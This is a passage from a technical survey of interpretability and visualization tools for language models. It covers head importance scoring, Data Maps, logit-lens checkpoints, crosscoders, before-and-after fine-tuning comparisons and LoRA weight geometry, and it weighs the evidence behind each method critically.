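Masking a head sometimes raises the loss sharply on a few examples, which can dominate an average. Sheth and colleagues therefore split the problems into three or five subsets, measure the loss with the head masked in each, and take the median before subtracting the average loss of the intact model. If the rises in three subsets are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the mean is 0.15 but the median is 0.03. They report that without this step, rankings are less stable and lead to worse pruning decisions. However, the median can give a low score to a head that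 matters a great deal for a rare kind of problem, because it treats a real but infrequent effect like noise.

The scores were very uneven. In Llama-3, a small number of heads had by far the largest effects, notably in the first three layers, the last two, and layers 11 to 14. Most heads in layers 15 to 27 had almost no effect. In Mistral, the critical heads were mainly in the first six layers, and the differences in later layers were smaller.

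Sheth and colleagues use the scores to protect individual weights in important heads, and set the least valuable weights in the entire model to zero. They don't remove whole heads, because groups of heads in these models share keys and values. They compare their method with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input. With 20% of Llama-3's weights set to zero, their method scored 70.8% on a set of science questions, against 43.9% for Wanda. Wanda did better on school mathematics, with 72.1% against 65.4%.

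These results are weak evidence about the head scores, partly because the method also prunes the feed-forward layers, scoring them by the average of the heads in the same layer. Wanda scored 59.5% on mathematics with 10% of the weights removed and 72.1% with 20% removed. Removing more weights shouldn't normally improve a model that much, so some of the differences between methods may be chance. Sheth and colleagues didn't try a gradient-based head score in the same procedure, which would have shown whether direct masking is worth the extra runs.

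### Reading the heatmap

The scores in an importance heatmap depend on the trained model, the data set and the task. Hao and colleagues found that the important heads were much the same for three tasks that compare two sentences, but different for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Agreement is better within a single task, though far from complete. Michel and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head on two test sets for the same task, one of them from a different domain, and found correlations above 0.5. At 0.5, one set of effects accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

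Importance also depends on when one measures it. Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model after different amounts of training. After one or two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From epoch 10 on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its original score. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) reports that masking even the highest-ranked heads during fine-tuning gave comparable results on a summarization task, presumably because other heads learned to do their work. A head can therefore score high because the finished model relies on it, even if a model could learn the task without it.

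Normalising sound scores can make them misleading. Michel and colleagues divide each score by the length of the vector of scores in its layer. If one layer has raw scores of 3 and 4 and another has 0.03 and 0.04, the lengths are 5 and 0.05. Both layers therefore get 0.6 and 0.8, although the heads in the first matter a hundred times as much. By default, Hugging Face then rescales all scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The four heads become 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the head with a raw score of 3 looks useless and the one with 0.04 looks vital.

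Rescaling scores to a 0–1 range also guarantees that some head gets the strongest colour, even if all the heads matter about equally. T3-Vis normalises its heatmap too. Comparisons between layers or checkpoints should therefore use the raw numbers, and a pale block doesn't necessarily mean zero importance.

The Hugging Face script also appears not to reset the gradient of the gates between batches, so each new gradient is added to the earlier ones before the script takes the absolute value. Positive and negative effects can then partly cancel, which Michel and colleagues wanted to avoid.

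One can check any ranking by computing it separately on two halves of the data. If a head ranks near the top in one half and in the middle in the other, its score is too unstable to interpret. For heads that pass this check, one can measure the loss with the head masked, which takes one extra run per head. Before concluding that ten low-scoring heads are unnecessary, one should mask all ten together, because some may compensate for others when heads are masked one at a time.

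## How can a researcher watch a model change during training?

An importance score or a t-SNE map describes a single checkpoint. To see how a model changes, a researcher has to repeat a measurement on the same object at many points in training. That object can be a training example, a prediction at one position in a prompt, or a feature in the hidden states.

### Following training examples

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced the Data Map, the second layout of T3-Vis's projection view. If pₑ is the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label at the end of epoch e, the map's two axes are the mean over E epochs, called confidence (μ), and the standard deviation, called variability (σ):

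μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

Suppose a text scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three epochs. Its confidence is the mean, 0.5. The deviations from the mean are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so its variability, the standard deviation, is √(0.18/3), or about 0.24. A second text that scores 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 has a confidence of about 0.07 and a variability of about 0.02.

Most examples in the four data sets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped were what they call easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. The second text above is hard to learn, because the model gave its label a low probability in every epoch. The label may be wrong. One hard-to-learn item in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, describes Amy's handwriting as meticulous and Cynthia's as sloppy, but is labeled with Amy as the careless one.

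The first text belongs to the region called ambiguous, where variability is high. The name can mislead, because the map ignores the order of the epochs. A text with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would land at the same point as the first text, although the model would be forgetting it and learning the first. In a short run, many "ambiguous" examples may be ones that the model learned halfway through. Plotting each example's three probabilities in order would show which ones these are.

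To test whether low confidence indicates wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande's training data, retrained RoBERTa-large, and fitted a simple classifier whose only input was the model's confidence on each example. The classifier separated flipped from clean examples perfectly. But the researchers had flipped only easy examples, and real annotation errors are probably more common on difficult ones.

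They then ran the classifier on the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels or the classifier's output. On WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. On SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. (They describe drawing 50 examples from each group, which can't be right for a group of 31.)

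A flagged example is therefore well worth checking, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an example is sound. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples have a problem, the classifier missed about 5,200 and found about 21. The same calculation for SNLI gives about 19,400 missed and 11,400 found. These numbers are rough because each rate comes from a sample of about 50. But even if the WinoGrande rate were only 1%, the classifier would have missed nearly all of that dataset's problems.

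Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, cite the Data Map paper as one that treats error detection as a minor contribution without evaluating it thoroughly. They reimplemented 18 methods, including the paper's confidence score, for a common test. *Are LLMs Better than Reported* (2024) instead has several language models relabel the data and flags examples where they confidently prefer a different label. This approach doesn't require a training run, so it can't show how a researcher's own model learned.

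Some researchers go further and delete the hard-to-learn examples. *Smart Cuts* (2025) does this when training models to find security vulnerabilities in code. This is risky if some of those examples are difficult but correctly labeled. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande, accuracy on a related test from another source was 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the full data and 85.6% for a random third. The most ambiguous third did slightly better, at 87.6%. Training on either the hardest or the most ambiguous third lowered accuracy on WinoGrande's own validation set by one or two points. Training on the most ambiguous 17% or less failed, and accuracy stayed at chance. With the 17% subset, training worked once they replaced a tenth of the examples with easy ones.

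The map also depends on the training run. On WinoGrande, the average correlation between runs with different random seeds was at least 0.75 for both measures, so the map is fairly stable overall, but individual texts can move between regions.

### Following a prediction through the layers

A Data Map shows which examples a model learned, but not where in the model the answer appeared. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) addresses this by applying the logit lens, which reads a hidden state as a next-token prediction, to a series of checkpoints. The tool runs in a web browser, and its main display is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token of the prompt. Each cell contains the most probable next token and is coloured by that token's probability.

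A slider above the grid sets the training step, and cells flash when their top token changes. If the user clicks a cell, a trajectory panel plots token probabilities there across all checkpoints. It shows the final model's top three tokens, the correct answer and any others the user adds. Another view colours each cell by the step at which it first showed its final answer. The tool comes with eleven models, and a locally installed version also accepts a user's own checkpoints, so it can display a fine-tuning run.

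The main example uses Pythia-70M and the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". Pythia is a family of models made for research on training, with 154 public checkpoints per model. At step 16 of 143,000, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. By step 64, five common tokens, such as the comma and "the", filled 67% of all grid cells across 16 prompts. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction in the final layer at step 8,000. For most of the period from step 12,000 to step 56,000, it was no longer the top prediction, and its probability fell as low as 0.030. It was the top prediction at 10 of the 38 checkpoints in the tool, including the last, where its probability was 0.082.

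Okada and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a fact, lose it and recover it. The curve shows this for one prompt, but a token that leads with a probability of 8% can lose the lead after a small change in the weights. The step at which the token first ranks top is therefore an unreliable date for when the model learned the fact, and the trajectory panel is better evidence than the grid. A researcher could reword the prompt to check whether the dip between steps 12,000 and 56,000 remains.

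The training step at which an answer first ranks top doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. "Tokyo" first ranked top at step 72,000 in the 14-million-parameter model, 8,000 in the 70-million model, and 32,000 in the 160-million model. For the city of the Eiffel Tower, only the largest of the three ever ranked "Paris" top, and "Paris" had dropped to third by the end of training. Okada and colleagues also describe a progression in Pythia-70M from code (step 1,000) through idioms and grammar (2,000 to 3,000) to facts (8,000 to 32,000). This hypothesis is interesting but rests on a handful of prompts.

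### When the display itself introduces changes

A browser tool has to keep its downloads small, often by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so if the largest weight in a matrix is 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart. If a single outlier grows to 10, they are about 0.08 apart, and every weight smaller than about 0.04 in magnitude rounds to 0.

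Okada and colleagues measured how often compressed versions of Pythia-70M gave the same top token as the full-precision model. With 8-bit weights and one scale per matrix, agreement in the final layer was 88% at step 8,000, 69% at step 64,000 and 52% at step 143,000. They attribute the decline to outliers that develop during training. Someone using a tool that loads these 8-bit versions would have seen predictions change over time partly because of the compression. Using a separate scale for each channel of a matrix raised agreement at step 143,000 only to 71%. Storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32 kept agreement at 100% at all three steps and halved the file size.

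The LensLapse paper cautions that this numerical accuracy doesn't make the readings reliable as interpretations. In the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's own output, so the curve for "Tokyo" correctly records what the model predicted. In earlier layers, the logit lens still has its usual weaknesses. These weaknesses could also vary between checkpoints, so a word might appear in a cell because the lens had begun to suit that layer, without any change in what the model had learned. LensLapse doesn't yet support the tuned lens.

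Even the final layer can give a misleading date, because the unembedding matrix, which the lens uses to decode hidden states, also changes during training. If h is the hidden state and w is a token's vector in that matrix, the token's score h · w changes between two checkpoints by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

If h stays at (1, 2) while w moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the score rises from 1 to 3. The model is now more likely to predict the word, even though the hidden state has not changed.

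*Learning to Read Out* shows that this matters early in training. By step 512, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. In the three Pythia models studied, the unembedding matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. LensLapse's date for code falls inside this window, and its date for "Tokyo" falls well after it. The study didn't include Pythia-70M, but if the same holds there, the date for code may partly reflect when the model became able to express what it had learned.

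A researcher can decode an early checkpoint's hidden states with a later checkpoint's matrix. Decoding Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 with the final matrix raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when the final matrix was first rotated to match the early one as closely as possible. The improvement therefore depends on how the two checkpoints' coordinates line up, so the swap doesn't cleanly measure what the hidden states contain.

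### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a long list of directions, using only a few for each token. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns, so the autoencoder isn't limited to single tokens as the lens is. Training a separate autoencoder for every checkpoint doesn't work well for studying change, because feature 12 in one checkpoint's list has no connection to feature 12 in the next checkpoint's.

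A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for all checkpoints together. Let hₜ be the hidden state of the same token at checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜhₜ + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

The first line combines the hidden states from all checkpoints into a single set of feature activations f. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state from f using that checkpoint's own matrix Dₜ. The matrices Eₜ and Dₜ and the constants b and cₜ are learned, and σ is a function that sets most activations to zero.

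Each feature has one column in every Dₜ. A penalty on using features shrinks that column towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help rebuild the hidden state, so the column's length measures the feature's strength. If a feature has an activation of 2 on some token, and its column has lengths of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 at three checkpoints, it adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 3. The activation is the same at every checkpoint, so if a feature first responded to "dog" and later to all animals, the crosscoder would have to represent it as two features, one fading and one growing.

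Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features already existed in the random initial weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of a sample of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

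The loss fell steeply before most of these features formed. Ge and colleagues found that in this early period the models mainly learned how often single words and pairs of words occur. This is consistent with LensLapse's grid at step 64, which is filled with commas and "the". The steepest part of a loss curve may therefore be a poor guide to when a model learns most of its concepts.

A feature can be strong without affecting the task a researcher cares about. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimate each feature's effect on a task. They fit crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and use integrated gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would change if the feature were zero. If IEₜ is this effect at checkpoint t, the checkpoint's share is

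RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the important features continued to shift from particular word pieces to grammatical classes. An accuracy curve would have missed this.

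The shares don't show the size or direction of an effect. Effects of +0.2 and −0.2 at two checkpoints give shares of 0.5 each, even though the feature helps at one checkpoint and hurts at the other. Bayazit and colleagues reduce the problem of size by looking only at the features with the largest effects. They acknowledge that their feature labels are partly subjective, that gradients don't guarantee causation, and that the choice of checkpoints affects the conclusions.

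Pythia-1B trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the rise in its accuracy occurs between roughly steps 64 and 2,000. That overlaps with the turning point near step 1,000 and with the period when the unembedding matrix changes most. The three results come from one family of models with similar training recipes, so they don't establish a general law of training. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different recipe, *Learning to Read Out* found the largest change in the matrix at a similar fraction of training, but couldn't distinguish the peak from chance.

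### During the run or afterwards

Crosscoders need saved checkpoints, and the LensLapse results come from finished runs. T3-Vis is similar, though a user can run its preparation script between epochs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *An In-Situ Visual Analytics Framework for Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the visualization conference IEEE VIS, that logging first and analysing later is becoming impractical for three reasons. The data from a long run are usually too large to store in full, writing them to disk slows training, and the analysis comes too late to stop a run with bad settings. Their framework, which they support with case studies, extracts a smaller set of features during training and displays them immediately.

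The idea is older than large language models. *DeepTracker* (2018), which presented a tool for studying the training of image networks, described real-time use as an urgent need. *A System for Real-Time Interactive Analysis of Deep Learning Training* (Shah, Fernandez and Drucker, 2019) addressed a related problem, that researchers have to decide what to log before a run begins. If the loss stops falling and nobody has logged the gradients, the researcher usually has to stop the run, change the code and start again. The paper's system, TensorWatch, places a small program inside the training process that answers new queries as they arrive and adds almost no overhead when there are none.

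More recent tools also let users intervene in training. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) describes a dashboard that lets the user change the learning rate, replace training data or return to an earlier checkpoint during a run. In one test, an expert fine-tuned GPT-2 while watching the dashboard and reached a lower validation loss than a run with a fixed schedule. This was a single comparison, and a better schedule might have done as well as the expert. Another test started with a learning rate 500 times that of the fixed schedule. A language model that read the logs and could halve or double the rate stabilized training.

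These live displays still show fairly crude information. The dashboard plots quantities such as the loss and the size of the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues leave measures based on hidden states to future work. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) shows activations and weight changes as they happen, but it handles small fully connected networks and is mainly for teaching. Live intervention also makes a run harder to reproduce, since two experts may react differently to the same curve. Zhang's group therefore logs every command so that others can replay it.

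A researcher who analyzes a model after training can ask questions nobody thought of during the run, provided the right data still exist. Weights usually take less storage than hidden states. For 10,000 texts of 100 tokens, the hidden states of the smaller BERT take up about 37 gigabytes per checkpoint at four bytes per number, whereas its weights take up less than half a gigabyte. But larger models need more storage for their weights. LensLapse's 38 checkpoints of Pythia-70M need about 5.4 gigabytes, while all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B would need about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The analysis can also take hours of computing time. Bayazit and colleagues estimate about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for a crosscoder over two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, and 12 hours for three.

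Researchers therefore leave gaps between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used all 20 available checkpoints before step 10,000 but only 12 after it, and the last eight are about 14,000 steps apart. A feature that formed and faded within one of those gaps would not appear in their results. Similarly, "First ranked top at step 8,000" means that "Tokyo" wasn't on top at any earlier checkpoint in the tool, though it may have been between two of them. Because the checkpoints aren't evenly spaced, 10 of 38 checkpoints isn't a quarter of the training time.

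Extra checkpoints help most where the model changes quickly, but it is hard to know in advance where that will be. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain et al., 2025) shows that standard statistical tools such as PCA and hidden Markov models can divide a run into phases that the loss curve doesn't make obvious. A researcher could find such phases in a first run that uses little compute, then save more checkpoints around them in the next run. A live display could also trigger extra saves within a single run when a measure suddenly moves. Because the trigger would come after the change had begun, the training program would also have to keep its last few checkpoints and delete them only if nothing happened.

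## What do comparisons before and after fine-tuning reveal?

The most direct way to see what fine-tuning changed is to run the same text through the model before and after, and display both results together. But not every visible difference comes from the task. The 100 BERTs that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data varied widely in how much they relied on word overlap, so some of the differences seen in a single fine-tuned model are specific to that run. A second run with another random seed shows how much the results vary between runs. Other differences come from display choices, such as a threshold or a projection.

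### Tracing attention back from the classification token

DeRose and colleagues designed Attention Flows to compare pretrained BERT with a fine-tuned copy. The tool starts from the classification token, whose final hidden state the classifier uses, and works backwards:

1. In the last layer, it finds every token to which the classification token gives an attention weight above a threshold τ in at least one head.
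2. For each of those tokens, it finds the tokens that they attend to above τ in the layer before.
3. It repeats this down to the first layer.

The display draws each layer as a ring, with the classification token in the centre and earlier layers further out. Each ring contains only the tokens that the trace reached. Beside each token are 12 small marks, one for each head. A mark is turquoise if only the pretrained model has a strong link there, purple if only the fine-tuned model does, and half of each colour if both do. Users can change τ, follow a single head, or select two tokens to see the paths between them.

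Up to five circles above each word summarise the trace. The tool counts the heads in each layer that link the word to the traced tokens, halves the weight of the count for each layer back from the last, and averages the results over the layers. A word with counts of 4, 2 and 4 in the last three layers, starting from the last, scores (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2 and gets two circles.

DeRose and colleagues used attention rather than gradients because the pretrained model doesn't yet have a trained classifier, so the gradient of a class score would mean little. The lack of a trained classifier also complicates their comparison. The traces for both models start from the classification token, but pretraining used that token to predict whether one passage followed another, while fine-tuning used it to predict the class.

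One example is a pair of sentences about a sale. The first says that Hepburn's family "will receive" the proceeds, and the second says that the proceeds "go to" the family, so the first implies the second. The user selects "receive" in an early layer and "go" in the second-to-last layer. In both models, the paths from "receive" first pass through words in the first sentence. In the fine-tuned model, they then cross into the second sentence and pass through "family" and "hepburn" before reaching "go". The pretrained model also has strong links to the relevant phrase in the second sentence, but they aren't on the selected path.

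DeRose and colleagues concluded from this and other examples that the pretrained model attends mainly to nouns, while the model fine-tuned for entailment attends more to verbs, prepositions and possessives, which express how the nouns are related. On pairs that are not paraphrases, the fine-tuned model attended to the words that distinguish the two sentences. On question-answer pairs, words such as "what" connected the question to the answer.

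These observations come from selected sentences in three tasks. DeRose and colleagues acknowledge that the tool compares one example at a time and can't summarise a collection. They don't report how often each pattern occurs, any results from repeated seeds, or any test that removes a link. Their conclusion that the question-answering model is "not merely picking up on task-irrelevant details" therefore goes too far. The entailment model was right on only 68.6% of the development examples, and the same reassuring paths may well appear in the pairs it got wrong. Counting the paths separately for right and wrong answers would show whether they do.

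The threshold τ can also create a difference between the paths drawn for the two models. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.09 to 0.11, a τ of 0.10 makes the link look new, while a τ of 0.08 shows it in both models. The paths also don't show how strong their links are. With τ at 0.10, the tool draws both a path with three links of 0.9 and a path with three links of 0.11. Multiplying the weights along each path gives a rough measure of its strength, which is 0.73 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

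### Comparing what two adapters do to a concept

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train for a task while the original model stays fixed. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) presented a workspace for comparing adapters from AdapterHub, a public library that then held almost 400 of them. The user picks a concept, defined by two contrasting word lists, such as male and female first names. The tool gives each word one vector per layer, either by averaging its hidden states over up to 300 sentences from Yelp reviews or by feeding the model the word on its own.

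The first view uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A chart might plot each name by its average similarity to male pronouns on the horizontal axis and to female pronouns on the vertical axis. A name at (0.5, 0.6) is slightly more similar to the female pronouns. The axes mean the same thing for every model, so one chart can show two models.

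That doesn't work for the second view, a projection, because one map may be a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. The tool instead finds each word's ten nearest neighbours on both maps and shows how many are the same. It measures nearness on the flat maps, not among the original vectors, so the projection's errors affect the count.

Only the third view shows behaviour. It places each word according to the share of sentences containing it that a classifier labels negative. One of two adapters trained on film reviews labelled sentences with words for human qualities negative more often than the other did, whether the quality was good or bad.

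The main case is an adapter meant to remove gender bias from BERT. Its developers had found that it seemed to reverse the bias on one standard test. The workspace reproduced this reversal when words were fed to the model on their own. Most names, even male ones, were closer to female pronouns, and so were the names of countries. When vectors were averaged over real sentences, the effect disappeared, and male and female names no longer separated. Sevastjanova and colleagues conclude that the reversal was an artefact of using isolated words, which BERT rarely sees, and that the adapter eliminates gender information in context.

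The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong. The PCA projection could miss gender information that remains in a direction with little variance. A classifier trained to predict gender from the full vectors would be a better test, and the researchers who took part in the study suggested adding such classifiers to the workspace.

In another case, an adapter for recognising names produced four clusters on a PCA map of people and countries. To check whether PCA had created them, the team displayed all 768 numbers of each vector as a column of coloured pixels. Vectors in the same cluster had similar columns, so the clusters were not a product of PCA. But the two smaller clusters held rare first names, such as Nevaeh, and long country names, such as Trinidad and Tobago, and these words had much the same neighbours in the pretrained model. BERT splits rare words into pieces,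 which the tool averages. Sevastjanova and colleagues suspect that this averaging produced the two smaller clusters, which would mean that fine-tuning did not.

The workspace compares one published copy of each adapter, and the study reports no retraining with other seeds. But the study averages over many sentences, so its findings depend less on the choice of example than those from Attention Flows do.

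### The shape of the hidden states during fine-tuning

Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *TopoBERT*, avoid the flat map and draw a graph of which hidden states lie close together. Their tool builds this "mapper graph" in four steps:

1. Measure the length of every hidden state.
2. Divide the range of lengths into 50 equal intervals, each of which overlaps the next by half.
3. Within each interval, group the vectors that are close to each other in the full space.
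4. Draw each group as a node, and connect two nodes if they share a vector.

Each node is a pie chart of the labels of its examples. Its purity is

1 − H / H_max

where H is the entropy of the labels in the node, and H_max is the entropy if all labels were equally common. With two possible labels, a node with nine examples of one and one of the other has an H of 0.33 and an H_max of 0.69, so its purity is 0.53. An even split gives 0 and a single label gives 1.

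Rathore and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the meanings of prepositions and saved a checkpoint every five updates. At layers 9 and 12, tangled nodes with mixed labels became separate chains of nodes with nearly uniform labels, while layer 1 hardly changed. Most of the improvement came before update 70 of about 175. At update 50, one chain at layer 9 still contained a mix of examples labelled "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme". The sentences were all about money, which suggests that the model was grouping them by topic rather than by the preposition's meaning.

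Unlike DeRose and colleagues, the team followed up its visual impressions with measurements on the whole data set. Across checkpoints, average purity at layer 9 had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on held-out examples. However, both quantities rise quickly and then level off, and almost any two curves of that shape correlate strongly.

Their next test is more convincing because it compares examples at the same checkpoint. They matched each held-out example with its nearest training example and used the purity of the training example's node to predict whether the model would classify the held-out example correctly. The model classified nearly 80% of the held-out examples correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be right that often. The purity test's "correct" predictions were right more often than that, though the test missed some of the examples that the model got right.

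Some of the trends also held for RoBERTa and for a second task, labelling grammatical relations. But the researchers report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and they set the number of intervals and their overlap by hand. Because the intervals are equally wide, a single very long vector can change the graph. If most lengths lie between 10 and 15 and one is 30, the other vectors share only about a quarter of the intervals. Rebuilding the graph with different settings would show which chains depend on those choices.

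### Hidden states during LoRA fine-tuning

Many researchers now fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 768 by 768 matrix, setting r to 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) follows hidden states through such runs. Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points by connecting all pairs within a distance ε and recording which pieces and loops appear and disappear as ε grows. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1, the points are separate while ε is below 1. At 1 the sides connect, which joins the points into one piece and creates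 a loop. At about 1.41 the diagonals connect and fill the loop in, so the loop lasts from 1 to 1.41. A loop that lasts over a wide range of ε indicates a real hole in the data. The method uses distances in the full space, so it needs no projection.

The team fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful responses, harmless responses, or a mixture of both. At each checkpoint, they recorded the last token's hidden state for each prompt in a fixed set and computed how much the record of loops had changed since the previous checkpoint. The change peaked very early, near step 20 in Gemma-3-1B and between steps 5 and 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

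This result has unusually good controls. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the movement was significantly more concentrated in the first third of the run than when the team shuffled the checkpoints. For three of the models, they repeated the early phase with three seeds, which changed both LoRA's starting weights and the order of the data, and got nearly the same curve each time. The average position of the points and the average distance between them also showed the peak, so persistent homology wasn't necessary to find it. These simpler measures returned to their baseline sooner, which Malhotra and colleagues take as a sign that persistent homology picks up further reorganisation. Some of that may be noise, since a random cloud of the same size produced about 238 loops.

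The paper also reports that the three kinds of training data change the shape in distinguishable ways, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Early in training, where the team had repeated seeds, the kind of data made no detectable difference, since at least 92% of random regroupings separated the runs as much as grouping them by data did, or more. The separation the paper describes appears at the end of training, where the team had only one run per kind of data and couldn't tell the effect of the data from that of the seed.

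The reorganisation also did not always show up in the behaviour the training was meant to change. In the three models without earlier instruction training, refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 2–3% throughout. Their next-token probabilities did change, and in the models for which the paper compares the timing, this change peaked within five steps of the peak change in the hidden states.

### Paths through the weights

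Researchers can also plot the LoRA weights themselves. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six data sets, including legal and engineering questions. They used PCA followed by t-SNE to plot each checkpoint's LoRA weights as a single point. Each run formed its own nearly straight line, which they interpret as a structured change specific to the domain.

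The picture doesn't show that. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so any run will tend to form a path, and t-SNE doesn't preserve straightness or the gaps between paths. With only one run per data set, the plot also can't show whether a second run on the legal questions would follow the first. And if the plot uses A and B separately, as the description suggests, doubling B and halving A would move the point without changing BA, and therefore without changing the model.

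In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) avoids this by multiplying the matrices before applying PCA. Paul trained some adapters to prefer responses that people had rejected as less harmless, and others to prefer responses rejected as less helpful. The first principal component separated the two groups perfectly, and the second was moderately correlated with the number of training steps (0.59).

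Paul registered the hypotheses in advance, but the runs in both groups shared one seed and differed within a group mainly in length, so they are more like snapshots of two runs than independent repetitions. The groups also trained on different texts, which the first component may partly reflect. A classifier trained to tell these adapters from healthy ones made no errors on held-out adapters, but the healthy ones came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it could have succeeded by detecting the training method. Paul also applied the classifier to adapters from a third method, which writes a chosen direction into the LoRA matrices without training. It rated all of them healthier than any adapter in the two groups, although the model could no longer produce coherent text with any of them.

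The best way to find out what causes a difference is to change one part of the training at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, did this with eight models that they trained on mathematics problems. They split each LoRA correction into independent directions and computed its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter:

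exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total squared strength. Two equally strong directions give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. The effective rank began to rise after about 25 steps of supervised fine-tuning at moderate learning rates. In reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, it fell at every learning rate tested.

The two methods differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues moved from one to the other in stages:

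1. supervised training on reference solutions;
2. training on the model's own correct solutions;
3. training on the model's own solutions, with the average reward for each problem subtracted;
4. full reinforcement learning, with new solutions generated during training.

The second stage behaved like the first, and the third like the fourth. The second and third used the same solutions, so the subtraction must have caused the change. The subtraction has two effects. If one of four solutions is correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the correct solution counts for less and the model also learns from the wrong ones. The four stages alone don't show which effect matters more, but they do rule out the source of the solutions and the generation of new ones during training as causes, which comparing only the first and last stages could not have done.

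## Do these views still work on large generative models?

A generative model makes a prediction for every token it writes, so it produces far more to inspect than a classifier does. If a model writes a 50-token summary of a 500-token article, each output token has a saliency score for every input token and every earlier output token, for a total of 26,225 scores. A classifier would have 500 for the same article.

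Large models also have many more heads. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 heads, compared with 144 in the smaller BERT. If each layer is drawn as a row in a window 1,280 pixels wide, each head gets a block 10 pixels across, which is large enough to show an importance score as a colour but much too small for a heatmap of attention weights. Prompts have become longer too, and for a text of 10,000 tokens, a single head of a decoder model computes about 50 million attention weights.

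### Adding the decoder

Li and colleagues designed their 2023 successor to T3-Vis for decoder models such as GPT-2 and for encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. The decoder in an encoder-decoder model uses self-attention to draw on the output so far and cross-attention to connect each new word to the source text. Cross-attention takes its queries from the output and its keys and values from the encoder's hidden states.

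The tool keeps the map with one point per document. Clicking a point opens a second map, which shows the decoder's hidden state at every step of the output. The decoder's importance heatmap splits each block into a blue half for the cross-attention head and a red half for the self-attention head. If the user clicks an output token, the tool shades the source text and the earlier output to show either the token's attention to each word or how much each word contributed to the token.

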